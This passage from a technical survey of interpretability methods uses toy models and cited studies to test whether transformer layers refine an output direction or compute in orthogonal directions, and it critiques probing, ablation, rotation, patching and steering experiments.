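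The state at a layer also contains what earlier layers added. To isolate one layer's contribution, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains its probes on the layer's update instead of the state. It also trains them on examples in one vocabulary and tests them on examples in another, so that they can't rely on particular words.

### Splitting the vector

To relate a probe's results to the two accounts, a researcher can train the probe separately on the full vector, on the vector's projection onto the output directions, and on the remainder.

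One useful way to choose the output directions is to use only the candidate answers. If the answer is one of ten digits, the differences between the digits' unembedding rows span nine dimensions, and content outside those nine is orthogonal to every difference between the answers' rows. This split tests the orthogonal-computation account.

The second covers the whole vocabulary. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, W = UΣVᵀ, orders the directions of the stream by how strongly they move the logits. If V_k holds the first k of them, then

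h = V_k V_kᵀ h + (h − V_k V_kᵀ h)

and the second term is the part the unembedding reads weakly. The tester should report results for several values of k, because the singular values rarely suggest an obvious cutoff. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, count only the weakest 5 percent of directions as nearly invisible to the output, which is 205 directions in the two 8-billion-parameter models they studied most closely.

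The property we probe for matters as much as the split. The table shows what linear probes trained on all four input pairs equally often recover from the three toy models after layer 2. The output direction is e1.

| Probe | Model R (refines) | Model D (drifts) | Model O (orthogonal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer ab, full vector | yes | yes | no |
| Answer ab, e1 only | yes | no | no |
| Answer ab, remainder | no | yes | no |
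| Fact a, full vector | no | no | yes |
| Fact a, remainder | no | no | yes |

If a probe for the answer succeeds on the remainder, that is evidence of drift, or of an answer computed early and stored elsewhere. A probe for a quantity used to compute the answer can detect Model O. In a real model, finding an input such as a is weak evidence, because the stream starts as the embedding of the current token and may keep it under either account. Finding a quantity that the model would have to work out, and that is neither input nor answer, is stronger evidence.

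A probe trained on the remainder also needs a matched control. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted a probe's direction from the states of small networks and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. In larger pretrained models, a property often stayed readable even after 256 directions were removed. Information this redundant will survive the removal of almost any small set of directions, so a good score on the remainder shows that the information is present outside the output directions, but not that it avoids them. To show that it avoids them, a probe on the projection onto k output directions would have to score worse than probes on projections onto k random directions.

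A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Nadaf found ten combinations of task and model in which steering worked but the logit lens did not reveal the answer. A small nonlinear network recovered the answer in five of them, and no decoder recovered it in the other five. But a nonlinear probe can also compute something the model has not yet computed. Given Model O's state after layer 2, it could multiply a by b and output the answer two layers before the model computes it.

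### What survives in the logits

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, come close to this comparison. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", with a one-word reply. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the picture from

- the residual stream, at whichever layer worked best;
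- the tuned lens's scores for the top two tokens, "Yes" and "No", across all layers;
- a larger set of final logits, two per layer of the model (66 to 82 in all);
- the final logits of "Yes" and "No" alone.

The larger set contains exactly as many numbers as the tuned-lens trajectory. All versions of a picture stayed on the same side of the split. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Scores are accuracies averaged over the categories, except in the last row, where lower is better.

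| Property | Residual stream | Lens trajectory | Larger set of logits | "Yes" and "No" logits | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of image noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Colour of the object asked about | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Size of that object | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Its position on a 3 × 3 grid | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.78 | 2.00 |

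The residual stream holds much more than the answer, but almost none of this extra information can be recovered from two logits. Noise often flipped the models' answers from "Yes" to "No", yet when the type of noise was predicted from these logits, the three models scored only 0.37 to 0.51, against 0.33 for guessing. The paper's text nevertheless describes noise as highly recoverable from them.

Each final logit is the dot product of the normalized final state and a token's row of the unembedding matrix, so a linear probe on a set of logits is a linear probe on that state restricted to the span of those tokens' rows. For colour, a probe on the larger set of logits did as well as a probe on the best full state. Most of the colour information was therefore nearly useless for telling "Yes" from "No" but visible through other tokens' scores. This fits the claim that a state can hold content orthogonal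 to the output direction, but it does not support the stronger claim that such content is orthogonal to the whole unembedding.

Some of the recovered "image" information may come from the question, which always named the object's shape and often its colour or material. Fedzechkina and colleagues analysed mentioned and unmentioned attributes separately and could still recover the unmentioned ones, though less accurately. They did not probe the remainder or random projections of equal size, and a random set of about 70 directions might preserve colour just as well.

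### Better features in the middle

If the last layers specialize in predicting the next token, middle layers should be more useful for other purposes. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing every layer of several language models, including Pythia and Llama 3. They used 32 tasks in which a model's vectors serve to classify, cluster or rank texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

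The training objective seems to affect where accuracy peaks. In AIM, an image transformer trained to predict the next patch of a picture, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in the language models. In four image transformers trained on other objectives, accuracy kept rising toward the last layer.

This is good evidence that the middle layers carry generally useful content, not just a worse version of the final prediction. It is weaker evidence about which directions hold that content, because Skean and colleagues didn't compare the features with the unembedding. Performance could also drop at the end without the last layers erasing anything. Clustering and ranking depend on distances or angles between whole vectors, so a large final write along the output directions could dominate these measures and hide content that a trained probe would still find. Both accounts allow for such a write.

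### A count that the model fails to report

The main objection to probing is that a model may never use the information a probe recovers. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, for example, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short passages and asked how many times something appeared. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of up to 0.997 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). But when the model had to choose among nine digits, it was right only 13.7 percent of the time.

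The probe's direction was almost orthogonal to the digits' unembedding rows, with cosines of at most 0.032 in magnitude. The largest is about two standard deviations for random vectors of this width, and Garcia found the alignment indistinguishable from chance. So the count was present in a direction almost orthogonal to the output directions, but the model mostly failed to turn it into an answer.

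Garcia attributes the failure to this misalignment, but the probe read the average state at the words to be counted, while the model answers from the last position, so attention has to carry the count from those words to the last position. Retraining only the digits' unembedding rows raised accuracy to 60.7 percent when the model had to pick a digit, but in free generation accuracy fell from 7.2 percent to 0. Training a small change to the attention blocks instead raised free-generation accuracy to between 94.5 and 97.0 percent. Much of the problem therefore seems to be in moving the count, which a misalignment measured at the counted words does not explain well. The probe also reached 0.977 at the first layer, so surface cues, such as where the mentions fall, may explain some of its success.

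### Brackets: readable depth, little effect

The model in Garcia's case gives wrong answers. A model is harder to test when it answers correctly and contains exactly the quantities that a sensible method would compute. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket still open. The main model had a width of 64 and handled 20 types of bracket, and the researchers scored it on pairs at least ten positions apart.

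They trained probes for depth (how many brackets are open) and for the distance between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. Then they removed the probes' directions from the residual stream and compared the damage with the damage from removing random directions. In a separate test, they blocked the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener.

| Intervention | Drop in accuracy | Drop with a random control |
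|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0 points | 20 points |
| Remove 8 distance directions | 1.5 points | 49 points |
| Remove 16 distance directions | 32 points | 63 points |
| Block attention to the matching opener | 97 points | 1.4 points |

The attention test used four harder variants of the task. Depth probes reached an R² of 0.71 to 0.89 on them, but removing the depth direction had no effect on accuracy. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models depend on attention to one particular position rather than on the depth and distance that the probes recover.

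The evidence for attention is strong, but the evidence that the model doesn't use depth or distance is weaker. The distance probe performed poorly, with an R² of −0.17 on ordinary test strings, so its directions may not be where the model stores distance. Depth doesn't determine which type of bracket to close, and the accuracy measure mainly tests that choice. The probes also use the output of the last block, after both attention blocks have run, so removing their directions there can affect only the final readout.

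Another test in the paper supports this last concern. Removing eight probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, reduced attention to the matching opener by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes' directions may therefore help the model find the right bracket before the point where removing them looked harmless. This result also needs a comparison with removing random directions, since removing eight random directions from the residual stream was already very damaging.

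### Arithmetic: a quotient the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, asked what a readable quantity contributes along a specific path through the network. They trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. Position D = 0 is the ones digit, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. The formula suggests computing B^D first, then dividing, rounding down and taking the remainder. The models were right 99.83 percent of the time on combinations of N and B they hadn't seen.

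The probes seemed to find these steps. The prompt lists N, then B, then D, so all three are available at D's position. At that position, the probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. The final answer became readable late, at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94.

A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.50 for the quotient, so simple correlations don't explain the probe's score. But probes on untrained networks with random weights sometimes did nearly as well as those on trained ones, which weakens the evidence from the probes. For the quotient at D's position, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. A random network mixes its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can closely approximate quantities the network was never trained to compute.

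Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from D's position. They ran a second prompt, the donor, and used its information in place of what attention carries from D's position to the output. If the output reads the quotient there, a donor with a different N should change the answer. A donor with N = 100 has a quotient of 6.25, so the answer should move from 15 toward 6.

| Donor differs only in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
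|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

So information about which digit to report reaches the output positions through this path, and they do not use the readable quotient. A search for the attention paths the task requires found mostly separate paths for N, B and D, which met at the output positions. Accuracy was 93.4 percent with only about a fifth of the possible connections kept.

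The finding covers only one path, so the models may still compute a quotient at the output positions, where Darade and Thorat did not break down the final calculation. Separate ingredients that combine late resemble Model O, but the study didn't measure the angles between those ingredients and the output direction, so we can't tell from it which account is right.

### What follows for a test

A probe can show that a layer holds content orthogonal to the output direction, but showing that the answer depends on that content requires an intervention. The answer may depend on only part of a probe's direction, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, which are directions from a learned dictionary. When they removed features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to, 13 to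 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

An intervention meant to remove information may have no effect because the information survived it. Jiang's networks had to report a running state, such as whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones. On two such tasks, removing a single probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 percent, which would usually count as evidence that the model didn't need the information. Jiang then kept removing directions until new probes scored near chance or 100 directions were gone. This eliminated 78 to 98 percent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 4 percent. Before concluding that a model doesn't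 use a property, a tester should train a fresh probe on the altered states and confirm that it can't recover the property.

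## Removing or scrambling directions

A researcher can test whether a model depends on the content a probe finds by removing a direction from the residual stream, running the remaining layers, and comparing the new output with the old one. The two accounts differ on which removals should damage the output.

### How directional ablation works

Let v be a vector of length 1 and h the state at one layer and position. Directional ablation subtracts the component of h along v:

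h′ = h − (v · h) v

To remove a whole subspace, the tester subtracts the components along the perpendicular unit vectors that span it. A more general version sets the component to a reference value m instead of zero:

h′ = h − (v · h − m) v

The tester has to choose v, m, the layers and the positions.

The direction v can be the output direction. The predicted token changes between positions, so the tester has to run the model once first to find which unembedding row to remove at each position. Alternatively, v can be a lens vector, a principal component of the states, or the average difference between two groups of states. The tester should then also report the angle between v and the output direction, because the result can't support either account without it.

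The usual values for m are zero and the average of v · h over many texts. Suppose the component averages 40 and always lies between 38 and 42. Setting it to zero moves every state by about 40, far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Setting it to 40 deletes the same information but moves each state by at most 2. A third option is resampling, which copies the component from another text chosen at random. This is useful for subspaces, because the averages of several components may form a combination that never occurs in practice.

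Removing v at one layer deletes only what the model has written so far, and later layers can write it again. Removing v at every later layer prevents this, but when v is the output direction, the test can't distinguish the two accounts, because removing v at the last layer deletes the answer under both. Similarly, if the tester removes v at only one position, attention may still copy it from another.

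### What the accounts predict halfway through

The table gives the final scores of the three toy models when a tester removes one axis after layer 2 of 4. Without the removal, each model scores 4.

| Removed after layer 2 | Model R (refines) | Model D (drifts) | Model O (orthogonal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1, the output direction | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| e2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| e3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If a real model refines an output direction, removing that direction halfway through the layers should lower the answer's final score by about as much as the first half had added. Removing an orthogonal subspace of equal variance should do less harm. If the model instead computes in orthogonal directions, removing the subspace should do more harm than removing the output direction, provided the subspace holds intermediate results needed for the answer. In a drifting model, removing the output direction should also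 do little harm, and removing the subspace should do harm only if it contains the direction that carries the answer at that layer.

The two directions need equal variance so that removing them disturbs the states equally. If m is the average, ablation moves each state by its deviation from the average along v, so the mean squared movement is the variance along v. A random direction, the most common control, doesn't meet this condition. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, it carries 1/4,096 of the total variance on average, while a main axis of variation can carry hundreds of times as much. If removing a direction does more damage than removing a random one, the reason may be that it changes the states more.

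None of the studies below makes both removals at the same depth with equal variance. Each tests only part of the comparison, which limits what its results can show.

### Why a small effect is weak evidence

In ten instruction-tuned models, Guda halved each state's component along the output direction, the predicted token's unembedding row, about an eighth of the way through the layers. This changed the output distribution by only 0.001 nats of KL divergence on average.

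Steady refinement predicts almost the same number, so this result is little evidence against the refinement account. If every layer contributes equally, the answer has an eighth of its final lead by then, and halving that removes a sixteenth of the final lead. For two candidate answers whose logits differ by 2, losing a sixteenth of the lead changes the distribution by about 0.0008 nats. Distinguishing the accounts requires complete removal at a later layer.

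Even removing the output direction completely halfway through the model may have little effect, because later layers can restore what was removed, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a model has four layers that only refine, and each closes half the gap between the current score and a target of 8. Starting from 0, the score rises to 4, 6, 7 and then 7.5. If a tester resets the score to 0 after layer 2, the last two layers raise it to 4 and then 6, so the removal lowers the final score by only 1.5. A small drop after removing the output direction therefore isn't evidence against refinement unless the tester also rules out self-repair.

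The tester can measure repair by running the ablated model a second time with the later layers' updates held at their original values. In the example, those updates are 1 and 0.5, so the final score is 1.5 instead of 6, and the repair is the difference of 4.5 points.

Another of Guda's experiments suggests that real models recover in a similar way. At the same early layer, Guda randomly rotated the part of the state within D, the few directions that vary most from prompt to prompt outside the predicted token's own direction. The rotation turned that part by 102 degrees on average. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within 0.2 to 1.7 degrees of its normal direction in the seven dense models. The three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward units, recovered less fully. On the most varied prompts, the largest of them was still 30 degrees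 off. Averaged over all ten models, the rotation changed the output on short questions by only 0.05 nats.

The angle could shrink because later layers repair the rotation or because they bury the rotated part under new content. To reduce the angle from 102 degrees to 1 degree by burial alone, they would have to add a vector about 90 times as long as the rotated part. The whole state of GPT2-XL grows only about eightfold, so burial probably isn't the full explanation, though the growth within D in Guda's models may be different. Measuring the length of the difference between the rotated run and the normal run would distinguish the two explanations, because repair shrinks that difference and burial leaves it unchanged.

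Normalization also scales up whatever remains after a removal. If a state has a component of 3 along v and 4 elsewhere, its length is 5. Removing v reduces the length to 4, and because the next block divides by that length, everything else is 25 percent larger in the block's input than before. This rescaling can also make a change to the state look misleadingly harmless. When Guda halved F, which contains more than 99 percent of the dimensions, the output changed by only 0.047 nats. That doesn't show that the model can do without F, because halving an entire state wouldn't change the next block's normalized input at all. When Guda instead shuffled F's coordinates and flipped their signs at random, which preserves F's length, the output changed by 2.8 nats, about 60 times as much.

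### Removing one direction at one position or everywhere

A small effect can also mean that copies of the information survive at other positions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how much these copies matter when a model's earlier answer influences its next one. The model is asked a yes/no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and then a different one about the same thing, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in another, so that the two differed in exactly one token. The effect to explain is the resulting difference in the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question. The study covers 3,600 ordered pairs of questions and 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

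Armstrong took the state at the first answer when that answer was "Yes", subtracted the state when it was "No", and averaged the difference over many questions. This gave one shared direction per layer. Armstrong fitted these directions on half of the topics and tested them on the other half. Each removal set the removed component to a reference value. The table shows the share of the effect that remained in the 19 instruction-tuned models after each removal.

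| What Armstrong removed | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|
| Shared direction, at all positions in a band of layers | −3% to 15% |
| Random direction, at the same places | 75% to 106% |
| Shared direction, at the first answer and one layer only | 16% to 88% |

The band covers the layers where later positions receive the information from the first answer. Those positions had already received some of it by the layer used for the narrow removal. In the model where 88 percent of the effect survived, someone who tried only the narrow removal might have concluded that the direction hardly matters.

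Armstrong also ran a check with a known result. At the first answer, the two conversations differ only along the directions that separate "Yes" from "No" for that question, so removing those directions there, at every layer, should eliminate the effect. Less than half a percent of it remained. A check like this shows that the code removes what it should before anyone interprets a small effect.

The random control is weaker than it appears in the table, because the shared direction has more variance than a random one. In ordinary text, variance along the shared direction was 2 to 23 times the average per direction in 18 of the instruction-tuned models and 63 times the average in Gemma-2-27B, where a random direction had 0.9 times the average. Removing the shared direction was therefore a larger edit than removing a random one, and some of its effect could be general damage.

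Armstrong checked for general damage by measuring perplexity on ordinary text. Removing the shared direction everywhere made Gemma-2-27B's perplexity 15 times as high. Most of that damage came from the first token, where many models have a few extremely large activations and direct much of their attention. When Armstrong left the first token unchanged, perplexity rose by 10 percent in Gemma-2-27B and by at most 1.3 percent in the other 18 models. No more than 14 percent of the effect between answers remained in any of them. General damage can't explain the loss of most of this effect, because the models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

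Removing the direction still changed some models' answers to questions asked on their own. Qwen3-1.7B kept the same answer on only 60 percent of these questions and Qwen3-4B on 66 percent. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a general tendency to say yes or no.

Both questions use the same two answer words, so the shared direction could overlap with the output direction for "Yes" minus "No". If it does, removing it at the last position would delete part of the second answer directly. The cosine between the two directions would measure this overlap.

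Armstrong also added a fixed step along the shared direction, toward an earlier "Yes", and recorded the second answer. In some models, the answer to every question moved toward "Yes", but in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 96 percent of answers moved toward "No". This suggests that the later layers combine the earlier answer with information about the second question, rather than the shared direction simply pushing the output toward "Yes". Similarly, a step along e2 in Model O raises or lowers the score depending on the sign of b. But Model O keeps a on an axis perpendicular to the output direction, and Armstrong's experiment doesn't show that the earlier answer is stored this way.

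### Removing the directions that a lens uses

Causal basis extraction, which Belrose and colleagues used to check the tuned lens against the model, first defines the influence of a direction v on a function f:

influence of v = average KL divergence of f(h′) from f(h)

Here h′ is the state with its component along v replaced by that component's average value. With the tuned lens as f, an optimizer searches for the most influential direction, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then removed each direction from the model's own states, at all positions at once, and measured how much the model's output changed.

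After layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, directions with more influence on the lens also had more influence on the model (rank correlation 0.89). None of the directions tested influenced the lens but not the model. However, even directions with little influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. One likely reason is that the lens reads each position separately, while removing a direction everywhere also changes what attention carries between positions.

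A lens and the model can depend on the same direction in different ways, so Belrose and colleagues also compared how their predictions changed when the state was altered. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, one position at a time. They measured whether the lens's prediction and the model's prediction shifted toward the same tokens. The agreement increased with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

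This correlation is good evidence that the tuned lens reads information the model uses. It is weaker evidence about whether layers refine an output direction or compute in orthogonal directions, because it doesn't show how close the influential directions are to the output direction. Variance may also explain part of the correlation, since removing a high-variance direction moves the states further, which tends to change both the lens's output and the model's. Comparing directions of similar variance would show how much of the correlation remains.

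Removing every token's J-lens vector at once could erase the whole residual stream, because these vectors outnumber the stream's dimensions and may span all of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of nonnegative weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors. The limit on that number is somewhat arbitrary, and they vary it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still produced fluent text, parsed its input and made many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning.

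The orthogonal-computation account predicts this kind of loss. For example, in the two-step question whose answer is "red", the direction for the intermediate step, "Mars", need not lie along the output direction for "red". The intact fluency is also weak evidence against strong refinement. If the word-like content of the middle layers were early guesses at the next token, suppressing it should also disturb ordinary text, unless later layers repaired the guesses.

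The loss of reasoning has other possible explanations. Any damage usually hurts complex tasks more than simple ones, so the fair comparison is with removing an equally large part of the state from outside the J-space. Suppressing the J-space can also remove the answer's vector. In the later middle layers, a token's J-lens vector lies partly along its output direction, so the damage may come from deleting an early answer. Keeping the answer's vector and suppressing only the others could test this.

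### Scrambling the main axes of variation

Because models largely recovered from a single early rotation, Guda also used a fixed random rotation to mix the state's components within one subspace at every step of generation, at about 70 percent of the network's depth. Rotation keeps the length of the state the same, so normalization can't compensate as it does after a removal. It also changes the state more than a removal does. Setting the part of the state inside the subspace to zero moves the state by the length of that part, while a random rotation typically moves it by about 1.4 times that length.

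Ten instruction-tuned models continued 80 story openings for up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. Guda recorded the position of the first token that differed from the normal output, counting from 0, and classified the differences. S contains the directions with the most variation after D, and "top of F" contains the next group after S. The average positions exclude runs in which nothing changed.

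| Scrambled subspace | Number of directions | First changed token | Essentially the same output | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 42.3% |
| S | 16 | 5.6 | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Top of F | 33 to 51 | 6.5 | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| Random | 12 | 22.9 | 67.2% | 1.5% |

The 22.9 figure for the random subspace comes from Guda's own summary of the work. A "different kind of response" might be writing advice instead of a continuation of the story. Only 2 to 9 percent of outputs became incoherent in each of the four conditions.

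When Guda scrambled D with a rotation, the first token changed on 64 percent of prompts. Guda says that D is orthogonal to the predicted token's direction, so the rotation does not change the component along that direction at the layer where it is applied. If so, the prediction depends on content outside the output direction, as the orthogonal-computation account requires.

The orthogonality is only approximate, however. Guda removes the predicted token's direction from each prompt's state, but then fits D's axes to all the prompts together, so the axes can still partly align with the direction of the token predicted for any one prompt. The predicted token also changes at every step of generation, while the rotation stays fixed.

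A larger problem is that D may contain the directions of competing tokens. If it does, a rotation within D could raise a competitor's logit above the predicted token's without changing the predicted token's component. Model R would then fail this test too. To find out whether D holds intermediate computation, a tester could exclude the unembedding rows of the most probable competitors from D and scramble only the rest.

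The random control has as many directions as D but much less variance, since Guda chose D to contain the most. Variance alone would also produce roughly this order of results, because scrambling a subspace with more variance moves the states further. The top of F is a more useful comparison than the random subspace because it holds 23 to 31 percent of F's squared length. Scrambling it still changed the output about five tokens later than scrambling D. This would be good evidence that D is special if both rotations moved the state by the same distance, so the test should measure that distance and adjust the rotations to match.

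Guda's most damaging interventions were on F. In one, the model received F from the previous generation step instead of the current one, and every output changed by the second token. In another, Guda rotated the directions along which F changes most from token to token (64 directions in nine of the models and 10 in the other). This made 92 percent of outputs incoherent.

The models depend on an up-to-date F, but this doesn't show that they compute there in directions that don't directly affect the output. The unembedding still reads F weakly, and F changes from step to step partly because the model predicts a different token each time. Rotating those changes may scramble the predictions directly.

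### Turning attention toward the output direction

Oskin rotated the value vectors, which attention averages across positions, by a small angle toward the output direction instead of removing content, and measured the increase in next-token loss. The control rotated them by the same angle in a random direction. Both rotations preserve the length of the values and the same share of their original content (at 10 degrees, each value keeps 98 percent of its original component), so the difference in loss must come from what the rotation adds.

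Oskin tested the five 12-layer models that trained successfully, using four random rotations for each. In another test, each position kept its own rotated value, with no averaging across positions.

| Angle | Damage compared with a random rotation | Same comparison without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 64 times (38 to 82 across models) | 1.05 times |
| 20° | 84 times (71 to 107 across models) | 1.14 times |
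| 40° | 16 times | not reported |

These results fit Oskin's explanation that if the values carried predictions, averaging would blur the predictions from different positions. Without averaging, each position receives only its own prediction, which does no special harm.

The ratio is smaller at 40 degrees because a random rotation that large also damages the model badly. This is a limit of the measure, since the ratio can fall even when both rotations do more harm. The test without averaging may have the same problem, because a model that can't move information between positions may already perform so badly that the direction of a small rotation hardly matters. Measuring that model's loss before any rotation would show whether the ratio is near 1 because there is no blur or because the model already performed badly.

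If the explanation is right, it gives a reason for attention to avoid the output direction, but it doesn't show that the middle layers compute the answer elsewhere. Model R would be just as sensitive because it keeps its running total on e1. A stray vector added along e1 changes its score directly, while one added along e2 has no effect.

The explanation also doesn't directly cover the feed-forward blocks. In layers 1 to 7 they write as far from the output direction as attention does, even though they have no averaging to protect against. Oskin suggests that they write in the same orthogonal directions as attention because the content they read and add to already lies in those directions. The rotation experiment didn't test this, because it changed only attention's values.

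## Replacing directions to change the answer

Removing a direction can show that a model depends on it, but many other kinds of damage would also make its answer wrong. Replacing what the direction holds is a stricter test, because researchers can predict the new answer. If a model holds "spider" while it works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change its answer from 8 to 6, which general damage would rarely do.

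Researchers replace content in two main ways. Patching copies part of the state from another input, called the donor. Steering adds a vector to the state, often the difference between two average states.

### Choosing the donor

The choice of donor determines what a patch can show. In the table, the toy models start with a = b = 1 and would score 4 without a patch. After layer 2 of 4, the tester replaces one coordinate with its value from a donor.

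| Patched axis | Donor | Model R (refines) | Model D (drifts) | Model O (orthogonal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | a = −1, b = 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| e2 | a = −1, b = 1 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| e3 | a = −1, b = 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| e2 or e3 | a = −1, b = −1 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

In the first three rows, the donor has the opposite answer, and patching an axis other than e1 changes the score of both Model D and Model O. The change alone therefore doesn't show whether the axis held a drifting answer or a fact used to compute one. In the last row, the donor has the same answer as the original input. Copying its running total into Model D changes nothing, but copying one of its facts into Model O reverses the answer. Neither input gives the reversed answer on its own, so the later layers must have combined the donor's fact with one from the original.

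### Month arithmetic

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, used steering to find where a model stops depending on the words of a question and starts depending on its answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is", one for each combination of twelve intervals and twelve starting months. They counted whichever of the twelve months had the highest logit as the model's answer. Llama was right on 95 percent of prompts, Mistral on 85 percent and Qwen on 70 percent.

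They built two kinds of steering vector for each layer. An input vector is the average state of one month's token minus the average state of another's, and they added it at the position of the starting month. An answer vector is the average state at the last position when the model predicts one month minus the average when it predicts another. They then measured how much each vector changed the logit difference between the new and old answers. They also tried changing only the direction of the state or only its length.

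| Edit | At the input token | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Add the steering vector | works in roughly the first two thirds of the layers | works in roughly the last third |
| Change only the direction | fails at every layer | works in roughly the last third |
| Change only the length | fails at every layer | fails at every layer |

Changing the interval instead of the starting month also worked in the early layers, so the early effect doesn't depend on the input and the answer both being months.

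The toy models give different results for answer vectors. In Models R and D, the answer vector, which is the difference between the two answers' average states, grows with every layer. Adding it after layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 changes the score from 4 to 2, 0, −2 and −4. In Model O, each fact averages to zero for both answers, so the vector is zero until layer 4 and the scores are 4, 4, 4 and −4. The month prompts are similarly balanced, because each correct answer occurs once with every starting month. The sharp transition that Haim and McNamee describe is therefore closer to Model O than to an answer that builds up steadily from the first layer.

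However, this doesn't show that the model computes the answer at that depth. The answer could build up at another position before attention carries it to the last one. Attention may also explain why input vectors stop working, because changing the month at its original position has no effect once attention has carried that information to the last position. The answer vectors come from average states, not from the unembedding, so the fact that they work in late layers doesn't show whether the answer already lies along the output direction. Measuring the angle between these vectors and the months' unembedding rows would help settle this.

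Haim and McNamee conclude that direction controls the prediction only in the late layers. They replaced a token's direction with the average direction for the target month and kept the original length. This worked in the late layers, which supports their conclusion, but its failure in the early layers is puzzling. In the first layers, a month token's state is still close to its embedding, so replacing its direction should be almost the same as typing a different month. Until someone explains the failure, it is weak evidence that early directions don't matter. The failure of length-only changes is less surprising, because normalization removes most of their effect.

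In ordinary Wikipedia text, the transition was less clear. Haim and McNamee compared the angle between pairs of states with the difference between the model's predictions. For states at different tokens, the two were unrelated in early layers but related in late ones. But when every state came from a full stop at the end of a passage, the relationship strengthened gradually with depth. Some of the apparent sharpness may come from differences between the current tokens, which hide an earlier, weaker signal. The steering results cover only one task with twelve possible answers, so the boundary may fall elsewhere on other tasks.

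### When the second step comes too late

Two-step factual questions have a known intermediate result, so researchers can look for it separately from the answer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find John Lennon, the bridge entity, before it can find Yoko Ono. They tested six Llama and Pythia models and removed questions that a model could still answer when they were shortened, for example, to "The spouse of Imagine is".

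They read states with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a second prompt and has the model describe the entity that state represents. On correctly answered questions, they found the bridge entity at the position of "Imagine" in 46 to 75 percent of cases, and the answer at the last position in 71 to 86 percent. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer at layer 16.9. Feed-forward updates, when decoded through the unembedding, did not have the predicted token as their top token until about layer 33.

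This gap of 16 layers suggests that the model represents the answer long before writing it along the output direction. But Patchscopes runs more of the model's layers on the inserted state, and those layers may finish a computation that was incomplete in the original state.

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that the models got wrong even though they could recall both facts separately. They suspected that the model sometimes finds the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second step. To test this, they used a procedure called back-patching, which inserts the state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the early layers could process the result of the first step. For 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one back-patch produced the right answer.

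That range is an upper limit on what back-patching can fix, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, and some might produce the right answer by accident, especially if that answer already ranked second. A useful control would insert equally large but unrelated changes at the same pairs of layers. The timing evidence is mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

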